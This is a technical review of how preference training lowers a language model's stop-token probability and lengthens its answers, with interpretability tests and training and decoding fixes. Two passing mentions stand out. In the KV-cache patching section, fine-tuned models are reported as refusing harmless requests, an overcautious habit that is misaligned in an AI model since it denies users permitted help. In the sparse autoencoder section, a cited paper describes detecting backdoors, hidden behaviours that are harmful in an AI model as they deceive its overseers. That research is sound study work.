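Attribution can also miss a component that acts through the rescaling. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Forcing its activation up made the final vector much larger. The rescaling then shrank the differences between logits, which made the model less certain about the next token.

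A change of this kind could look like EOS suppression. If only one other token is a likely alternative to EOS, halving the logit margin between them changes a stop probability of 0.9 to 0.75 and one of 0.1 to 0.25. The tuned model would stop less reliably at the ends of complete answers, even though no component had started to suppress EOS specifically. Recording $s$ in both models would help detect this change.

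### Reading the margin layer by layer

The logit lens applies the final rescaling and the output vectors to the residual stream after every layer, as if that layer were the last. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). Applying the logit lens to EOS gives a margin after each layer, so a researcher can plot one curve for the reference model and another for the tuned model over the same text.

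If the curves agree until layer 29 of 32 and then separate, the most likely cause is a component in the last few layers. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) notes earlier observations that the last layers often barely change the residual stream, so a component there that suppressed EOS after every sentence should be fairly easy to find.

However, the lens detects only information that already favours some tokens over others. A direction in the activations might encode that two of five points remain to be made, but have no effect on any logit until a later layer uses it. The change could therefore have started at the layer where the curves separate or at any earlier one. The lens also can't show whether later layers use the information it detects.

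### Splitting the change between the two models

Preference training can change the output vectors, the activations or both. Write $C$ for $w_{\mathrm{EOS}} - w_r$ with the gain $g$ multiplied in, and $x$ for the final residual stream divided by $s$. The margin is then $C \cdot x$. With a prime for the tuned model, the change in the margin splits exactly into two parts:

$$m' - m = (C' - C)\cdot\frac{x + x'}{2} + \frac{C + C'}{2}\cdot(x' - x)$$

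The first part comes from the changed output weights and the second from the changed activations. If training froze the output matrix and the final gain, as fine-tuning with small added weights often does, the first part is zero. If the first part is large and about the same after every sentence, the new output weights act like an EOS bias. This can happen even in a model without a bias parameter, if its final activations always share a component that the changed weights act on.

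The activation part splits further into one term per component, as the margin does. The largest terms show which components write a different amount toward EOS, but not why.

This calculation has to compare the end-of-sequence token with the same alternative token in both models. If the strongest alternative to stopping is "However" in the reference model and "Additionally" in the tuned model, part of the fall in the margin comes from the change of token, and a researcher should report that part separately.

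### Patching one model's activations into the other

Attribution and the logit lens describe a run of the network without changing it. Activation patching replaces some activations during a run with activations from another run, then measures the effect on the output. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a version for comparing two models. The researcher runs both on the same text and copies a component's output from one model into the same component of the other. On an object-tracking task, copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model.

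For EOS, both models would process the same fixed answer up to the end of a sentence. In the invented example, copying the late head's output from the tuned model into the reference model should lower the reference model's margin from +1.3 to about −0.1, unless the outputs of later layers also change. Copying the head's output from the reference model into the tuned model should raise the tuned model's margin from −0.2 to about +1.2. The first copy tests whether the head's output is enough to suppress EOS in the reference model, and the second tests whether the tuned model depends on that output to suppress EOS. A head could pass the first test and fail the second if the tuned model has a backup for it.

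A researcher can also copy the whole residual stream at the sentence end from one model to the other, one layer at a time. Copying it after the last layer transfers the entire activation part of the change, while copying it after an early layer transfers almost nothing, because both models receive the same token as input. A sharp rise in the amount transferred between two layers shows where the change reaches that token.

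Copying only the directions that a researcher expects to matter is riskier, because it can miss the cause. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in one such set of directions, a "Fourier plane", raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Copying a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0 percent. Similarly, if moving the activations along a length probe's direction left the EOS margin unchanged, the cause could still be in the same layer.

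A successful activation patch may identify a component that only relays a change from earlier in the network. The late head in the example might have the same weights in both models and write less toward EOS only because it receives a weaker signal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying a component's weights instead of its activations. If the tuned head's weights lower the reference model's margin, training changed the head in a way that contributes to the lower margin. If only its activations lower the margin, the change probably originates in an earlier component.

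Sun and colleagues used the method to compare base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The most likely sources of the new behaviour were in early layers. Heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on, and later components turned it into text. The test can miss a component whose new weights work only together with changes elsewhere, because that component will seem to do nothing when copied alone.

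### Changes made while reading the prompt

Patching at a sentence end does not show whether a change began earlier in the text. A tuned model could store a tendency toward long answers while processing the prompt, and attention heads could then retrieve it at each sentence end. Heads get information from earlier tokens through cached vectors called keys and values.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped this cache between three chat models and their fine-tuned versions. When an original model generated its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, it usually showed trained habits, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Trained skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer. Much of the effect came from a few positions, including parts of the chat template that were identical in every training example. The tokens that open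 the model's turn are also the same throughout a preference dataset, so they would be a good place to look for a stored tendency toward longer responses.

Loos and Eberle did not measure response length or EOS. The closest of their 12 tasks trained models to reason step by step even when told not to. In both Qwen models, this habit transferred with the cache. In the Llama model, either the cache or the fine-tuned weights alone were enough to produce it.

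The same swap of prompt caches would help separate the two accounts of longer answers. If the reference model generates long answers from the tuned model's prompt cache, the extra length depends on how the tuned model processed the prompt, as expected if the tuned model plans its answer's length. If the tuned model generates long answers from the reference model's prompt cache, its weights can produce the extra length during generation.

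Two of their findings are reasons for caution. The tuned models seemed to depend less on their own cache with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates. On one task, giving fine-tuned models the original model's cache throughout the answer caused repetition loops in 17 to 41 percent of completions, which would distort a measurement of length.

### A late component or a weaker completion signal

Together, these tests can distinguish a late component that lowers EOS everywhere from an earlier change in the signal that marks the answer as complete. The predictions for a simple version of each explanation are as follows.

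| Test | Late component lowers EOS everywhere | Weaker signal that the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sentence ends | Margin falls by a similar amount at all of them | Margin falls most where the reference answer ended |
| Copy the tuned model's middle-layer activations into the reference model | Little effect | Margin falls |
| Copy the tuned component's weights into the reference model | Margin falls | Little effect |

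The middle-layer patch is the most informative because the reference model's late layers then compute the margin from the tuned model's activations. If the margin falls, the tuned model must already have represented the same text differently before the late layers, perhaps as less finished. A larger plan for the answer would have that effect. The copied activations could also encode a different tone or topic, so the researcher should check that the patch lowers EOS more than it changes the ranking of the other tokens.

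### Stopping in networks with simpler tasks

Evidence about stopping mechanisms comes mostly from artificial tasks with an exact correct stopping point. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained pairs of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on strings of nested brackets. One network in each pair was trained with an EOS token at the end of every string, and the other was trained without EOS tokens. In both networks, the internal states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. In the network trained with EOS, the states within each cluster were also spread out according to how long the string already was.

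This dependence on position seems to have made the networks less accurate on long strings. On strings ten times longer than any in training, the networks trained with EOS scored 0.60 to 0.68 at choosing the right closing bracket, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for those trained without it.

Newman and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict whether a string could end at a given point. The probe was perfectly accurate on strings of lengths seen in training, even for networks trained without EOS. A network can therefore represent that a text is complete even if it has no output that ends the text. Preference training could change that representation, or only how much the representation raises the probability of EOS.

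In a second task, networks translated commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Once EOS became the most likely token, the internal state of the EOS-trained network stayed in one region, even when Newman and colleagues blocked EOS and forced the network to continue. It then often repeated the last action or added irrelevant ones. This might also contribute to the repetition that Lai and colleagues saw after DPO, if a language model's internal state gets stuck in a similar way once it has finished its answer.

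The position effect may not carry over to ordinary language. Leaving EOS out of training made no consistent difference in German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the many other cues to length in real sentences.

Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, changed the state of small recurrent networks to make them stop early. The networks had learned to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce EOS. With two copies left, a network's state was nearly the same whether the instruction had asked for three copies or four. Dräger fitted a transformation that maps a state to the corresponding state with one fewer copy left, and applied it between copies. In 94.4 percent of new sequences, the network stopped exactly one copy early and got every symbol before that right. Adding the average difference between such states instead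 worked in 72.8 percent.

Linear state-space models, another recurrent design, learned the same task with a different mechanism. Each of Dräger's models stored 64 pairs of numbers in its memory, and each pair rotated at its own speed. The pairs' effects on the EOS margin cancelled out during copying and added together when it was time to stop. Giving every pair a separate random rotation left at least 99.9 percent of the copied symbols intact, but the models stopped at the right step in less than 5 percent of cases.

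Both designs contained information about when to stop throughout the copying, while the EOS margin was still negative. A search only for components that push EOS up or down would have missed this information until near the end. But a recurrent network has to carry everything it retains in its current state, whereas a transformer can reread the text through attention. A transformer may therefore compute at each sentence end whether the answer is complete instead of maintaining a countdown.

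In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network closer in design to a chat model, a 48-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 XL that other researchers had trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. They found an "at-goal" feature that the model uses to decide when to end a ride, and a "give-up" feature that makes stopping more likely if the destination is still far away late in a ride. They also found a direction in layer 16 that controls whether the taxi wanders or takes the shortest path.

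Rides could therefore get longer in at least three ways: a weaker at-goal feature, a weaker give-up feature, or a more roundabout route. A chat model may also have one signal that the answer is complete and another that it has gone on long enough, and training could weaken either. The taxi model is still a poor guide to where such signals would be in a chat model, since a ride has a stated destination and an open question usually doesn't.

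### When a stop token does not stop

In reasoning models, researchers can insert an end-of-thinking token and see whether the model behaves as if it had finished. Koh, Choi and colleagues did this in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026), using two methods that cut reasoning short once the model seems sure of its answer. Some models continued to reason in what should have been the final answer, and later produced a second end-of-thinking token of their own. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 1 to 3 percent of responses for two models and in 16 to 34 percent for the other two.

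The problem was worse when the inserted token cut off more of the reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, on competition mathematics, it never occurred when the model had produced the first end-of-thinking token itself. The problem seems to arise partly because later tokens attend too little to the inserted one. When Koh and colleagues raised the attention scores for that token, the share of the same model's responses with a second end-of-thinking token fell from 20 percent to about 5 percent, and overall accuracy stayed near 87 percent. Raising attention to other tokens did not have the same effect.

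The token can evidently be separated from the internal change that normally accompanies it. Sheng and colleagues found a reasoning-length direction before the first reasoning token, which also suggests that much of the stopping decision is made earlier. EOS differs in that the decoding software ends the response when it appears, whatever state the network is in.

### Neurons and features tied to EOS

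Components that directly affect the EOS logit are fairly simple to find in a large model, because their output weights show which tokens they promote or suppress. Gurnee and colleagues used output weights to find neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium that raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years, and others that lower them. The suppressing neurons were most common in the last layers, and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern.

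Suppression neurons were much more active when the next token did belong to the group they suppress. A suppression neuron for EOS would therefore act mostly where stopping was plausible. If preference training strengthened it, stopping would become less likely at sentence ends and hardly change elsewhere, which is similar to the effect of an EOS bias. This is speculation, since none of the main families of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe concerns the end of a text.

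Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. These separate networks learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how to work out from the weights alone which tokens switch a feature on and which output tokens it promotes. Ranking features by how much they promote EOS would give a list of candidates to switch off one at a time.

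*Breaking the Block* (2025) identified features tied to the special tokens of chat templates by choosing those most active on the tokens. It reported better answers after steering with these features, judged on ten prompts. However, a feature that is active on an end-of-turn token responds when the model reads the token, after it has already stopped, so the feature need not have helped predict the token and cause the stop.

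*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) looked at requests for answers of one, two or three sentences. Some of the most active features appeared only when the prompt stated a length. These features may help control length, or they may only represent the request.

Comparing features before and after preference training requires a dictionary that covers both models. Crosscoders learn this dictionary from the two models' activations on the same text, in the hope of finding features that belong to only one model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that this may be too indirect for finding hidden behaviours, and that training on the difference between the activations should work better. The same argument would apply to a small change in stopping behaviour.

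No published comparison of this kind seems to have looked at EOS. Lai and colleagues and Liu, Liu and Cohan measured its probability at the output, after every component had contributed. It is therefore unknown whether DPO or RLHF lowers the stop probability through a late component, through an earlier signal that the answer is complete, or through many small changes spread across the network.

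## Changing the stop probability in training and decoding

Developers can shorten a tuned model's answers without knowing which part of the network made them longer. They can change the preference data, the loss, the training pressure on the EOS token, or the EOS logit during decoding. Training changes usually affect content as well as stopping. Adding a bias to the EOS logit during decoding doesn't change the weights, so it takes the least compute and is the most informative about the cause, but it is also the weakest option.

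### Changing the data

Removing the length imbalance from the preference pairs can sometimes keep answers from growing longer. On one of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues tried, it made PPO's answers shorter than the starting model's. But longer answers are sometimes preferred because they contain more of what the user needed, and a model trained on balanced data may learn less about including it.

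Another option is to train on shorter versions of good answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) compares this with directly training the model to raise the probability of EOS, using competition mathematics. To do the latter, the researchers cut each correct response right after its final answer and added a loss equal to one minus the stop probability at that point. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the EOS loss produced responses 2,979 tokens shorter than those from DCE, another training method in the paper, but accuracy was 4.65 points lower. Combining DCE with concise, verified rewrites gave better accuracy than the EOS loss.

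The EOS loss applied only after a correct final answer, where stopping should not reduce accuracy. The lower accuracy therefore suggests that the loss also raised the stop probability at earlier points, through the shared weights, or that the model began to shorten its working.

If training on new data shortens the answers, the old data probably contributed to their length. The result does not show how it did so, because a shorter chosen response teaches the model both to include less and to stop sooner.

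### Length normalisation in SimPO

The length penalty of Park and colleagues, SamPO and LD-DPO all modify the DPO loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score each response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 have sums of −300 and −200. Training with a loss based on sums would then strongly favor making the longer response more probable. The averages are both −1, so length alone creates no gap.

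Without normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. For a supervised Mistral-7B, removing normalisation lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. This win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Meng and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SimPO value is close to the value before preference training.

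Adding normalisation to the loss shortened answers by up to 25 percent. But SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26 percent longer than DPO's in three of the four main settings. SimPO made the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct 4 percent shorter than before training and those of Gemma-2-9B 17 percent longer.

The gradient offers one explanation for these mixed results. With $H$ again standing for the sum of a response's stop probabilities, the push on an EOS bias shared by all positions becomes, in units of the pair's weight,

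$$\frac{1-H(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{1-H(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the stop probability averages 1/250 per token in both. The stop probabilities sum to 1.2 and 0.8, so DPO pushes the EOS bias by −0.4 and SimPO by only −0.0017. But SimPO also divides the push on every other token by 200 or 300, so relative to the rest of the update, it suppresses EOS about as much as DPO does.

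Normalisation removes the extra weight that a reference-free sum gives to pairs with a longer chosen response. SimPO's improvement over its unnormalised version therefore suggests that this extra weight causes much of the extreme growth. It cannot explain the growth that remains after normalisation when the chosen responses in the data are longer.

### The objection to length normalisation

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that a model could lower a normalised loss by cutting poor responses short instead of learning what makes them poor. Longer coherent responses tend to be easier to predict per token, because the opening narrows down what follows. Short responses therefore tend to have a lower average log-probability, and lowering that average for rejected responses reduces the loss.

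The premise has good support. Average uncertainty fell with length in UltraFeedback responses for both base models that Gupta and colleagues tested, and Meng and colleagues measured correlations in the same direction. The conclusion is weaker because Gupta and colleagues derive it by treating the length of a rejected response as something training can adjust. The response's text is fixed during training, so only the token probabilities can change, and the loss makes EOS less likely at the end of a rejected response.

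The loss can still encourage early stopping. A long rejected response with several plausible endings can have an $H$ above 1, which pushes a shared EOS bias upward. If the model writes its own training responses over several rounds, shorter answers in one round could affect the next. The experiments in *REFA* measure overall length and quality, so they do not show whether poor answers in particular end early.

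### REFA's penalty on EOS

REFA adds a term to the loss that discourages the model from stopping where a response is shorter than others to the same prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take several scored responses to a prompt and split them at the mean score into a better set, $Y^+$, and a worse set, $Y^-$.
2. Compute $s(y)$, the average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta$, for each response.
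3. Find the length of the longest response, $L_{\max}$.
4. Minimise a loss that favours the better set and penalises the stop probability at the end of every shorter response.

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{E^-}{E^+}\right) + \lambda\sum_{y} p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid y)\,\big(L_{\max}-|y|\big)$$

Here $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the sums of $e^{s(y)}$ over the better and worse responses, $\gamma$ sets how heavily the worse responses count, and $p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid y)$ is the probability of stopping after the last word of $y$.

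Suppose a response has 100 tokens, the longest has 400, and the stop probability at the end of the short one is 0.8. With the published setting for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\lambda = 0.00001$, the penalty is 0.0024 and pushes the EOS logit down by 0.00048. If the prompt has two better and two worse responses with equal $s(y)$, the main part of the loss pushes the same logit by 0.008, about 17 times as much. But it pushes the logit up for a better response and down for a worse one, so its effect tends to cancel across responses. The penalty always pushes the logit down, even if the short response correctly answers a simple question.

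The next table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| REFA, all prompts at once | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| REFA, first of three rounds | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| REFA, second round | 50.8% | 47.9% |
| REFA, third round | 60.29% | 52.17% |

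The model wrote new training responses before each round, and the headline result comes from the third round. The raw win rate exceeded the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 points after the first round and by 8.1 points after the third, so longer answers probably account for part of the later gain.

The table does not show how much the EOS penalty contributes. Gupta and colleagues took the DPO and SimPO figures from Meng and colleagues, who selected training responses with a different reward model. Meng and colleagues report that a stronger reward model improved SimPO significantly. The comparison is fairer when both methods start from supervised base models and train on the fixed UltraFeedback responses. In that setting, REFA's length-controlled win rate was 25.6 percent with Llama-3-8B and 22.8 percent with Mistral-7B, compared with 22.0 and 21.5 percent for SimPO. REFA also learned from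 more than two responses per prompt, which may explain some of that difference.

Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty better in an ablation that varied only $\lambda$ when training the supervised Mistral-7B. Larger values gave longer answers, and a moderate value of 0.00005 best balanced length and quality. This is good evidence that training against EOS is enough to lengthen a chat model's answers. It does not show that DPO lengthens them in the same way, or that the only change is a later stop. The captions from the models that Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained against EOS, for example, were different from the beginning.

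### Training toward shorter answers

A similar term can shorten answers. Gupta and colleagues added $-\lambda \log p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid y)$, which rewards a high stop probability where each training response ended. Average length fell as $\lambda$ increased, and the length-controlled win rate peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 0.1 and then declined.

They also tried to make answers fit a fixed budget of $B$ tokens, with the term

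$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t<B} p_t(\mathrm{EOS}) - \frac{1}{|y|-B}\sum_{t>B} p_t(\mathrm{EOS})\right)$$

where $p_t(\mathrm{EOS})$ is the stop probability at position $t$. Average length moved toward the budget in tests with 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, but strict enforcement lowered answer quality. A single budget also suits varied prompts poorly, because it encourages padding in a short answer and an early end to a long one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some length distributions had two peaks. The formula also rewards EOS at every position after the budget, even in the middle of a sentence.

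*Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) instead changes the weight of the EOS token in the ordinary training loss. In the ideal case, this has the same effect as an EOS bias at decoding. If the training texts stop at some point with probability $q$ and the EOS term has weight $w$, the model minimises its loss by setting the odds of stopping to $wq/(1-q)$. This multiplies the true odds by $w$, as an EOS bias of $\log w$ would. A developer who can control decoding can therefore use the bias without training the model, and can adjust it later.

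A separate EOS term may also be unnecessary, since Lai and colleagues brought the stop probability close to the supervised model's by reweighting the tokens in the DPO loss.

### One constant at decoding

An EOS bias is a single number and requires no training. Users can set it on many hosted models through a logit-bias option, but they have to apply it to every stop token.

If the only effect of preference training were to halve the odds of stopping at every position, adding 0.693 to the EOS logit would exactly restore the old behaviour. The invented example below illustrates how real models differ from this. It lists a tuned model's EOS margins at the ends of sentences in three answers, under greedy decoding.

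| Prompt | After sentence 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Result of a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | −0.8 | −0.3 | +1.2 | – | Stops after sentence 1, which gave the answer |
| Four-step instructions | −3.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 | +1.6 | Stops after step 2 |
| An explanation with padding in sentence 2 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −2.8 | +1.4 | No change |

The bias trims the simple answer to one sentence, but it also cuts the instructions short and doesn't improve the third answer. No constant bias works for both of the first two, because trimming the simple answer to one sentence requires a bias above 0.8 and keeping the instructions whole requires one below 0.7.

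In the third answer, a bias above 3.5 would stop the model before the padding, but it would also remove the useful sentences that follow it. Sampling can produce different text, but if the model continues past the first sentence, the padding is as likely as before.

With sampling, a large bias can also end responses mid-sentence. A bias of 5 raises a mid-sentence stop probability of 0.0001 to about 0.015, enough to cut off about half of all responses within 50 tokens. Applying the bias only at sentence ends avoids this, though the answer can still be incomplete.

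In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested a much more flexible constant, with a separate learned bias for every token in the vocabulary. They rewarded short answers to mathematics problems and kept only settings that preserved accuracy on validation problems. The comparison method trained the model's weights to produce short, correct answers.

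| Model | Original | Constant biases | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 tokens | 864 | 466 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 tokens | 299 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 tokens | 1,018 | 276 |

Even with more than 100,000 adjustable parameters, the constants shortened answers by at most 8 percent. Stronger settings eventually made answers end early and reduced accuracy. Cohen and colleagues explain that a constant stays the same whether or not a step is safe to omit. The trained Gemma model's answers were five or six tokens long, so training had evidently removed nearly all the written working.

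Their theory also applies to EOS. The best correction to a logit generally depends on the prompt and the text so far. A constant is exactly right only if the best correction is the same in every context, apart from a shift common to all tokens. In RLHF, the change in the log-odds of stopping depends on how much better or worse continuing is than stopping, which varies from one sentence end to the next.

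Length control can work better when it takes the text into account. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to estimate length from the text so far and uses it to score candidate tokens during decoding. Adding this scoring to a method that revises answers up to eight times reduced the average deviation from a requested length from 14.0 to 5.8 percent. It requires training and running an extra model.

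### Choosing where to act

The first step is to repair any stop-token mismatch, for example by merging equivalent stop tokens as in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, because a bias set before the repair will be wrong after it.

The next step is to find the EOS bias that brings the tuned model's average length back to the reference model's. It helps to follow Lee's precaution of choosing the bias on half of the examples and evaluating it on the other half, so that it does not overfit one set. One can then examine the shortened answers to decide what to change.

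| What the check finds | Where to act |
|---|---|
| The model produces a stop token that the decoder ignores | Correct the decoder's stop list |
| Training penalises a valid stop token | Merge equivalent stop tokens in the training signal and retrain |
| Shortened answers are complete and match the reference model's content | Keep the EOS bias |
| Shortened answers break off, or differ from the reference model's early on | Change the preference data or the reward |
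| Some answers are complete and others break off | Change the data or the loss first, then set a new bias |

If users will run the model with software the developer doesn't control, a small EOS term in training can replace the bias. The developer should then check accuracy as well as length, since the mathematics experiment shows that direct pressure on EOS can reduce accuracy.

When the content has changed, concise rewrites address padding by showing the model what to leave out, but an EOS bias in either direction does little to restore missing content. Lee instead added objects to the tuned models' captions if the base model had named them with high confidence. On new images, this brought three models within one point of the base model's recall, but only 41 to 45 percent of the added objects were in the picture. Lee suggests rewarding coverage of verified objects during preference training.
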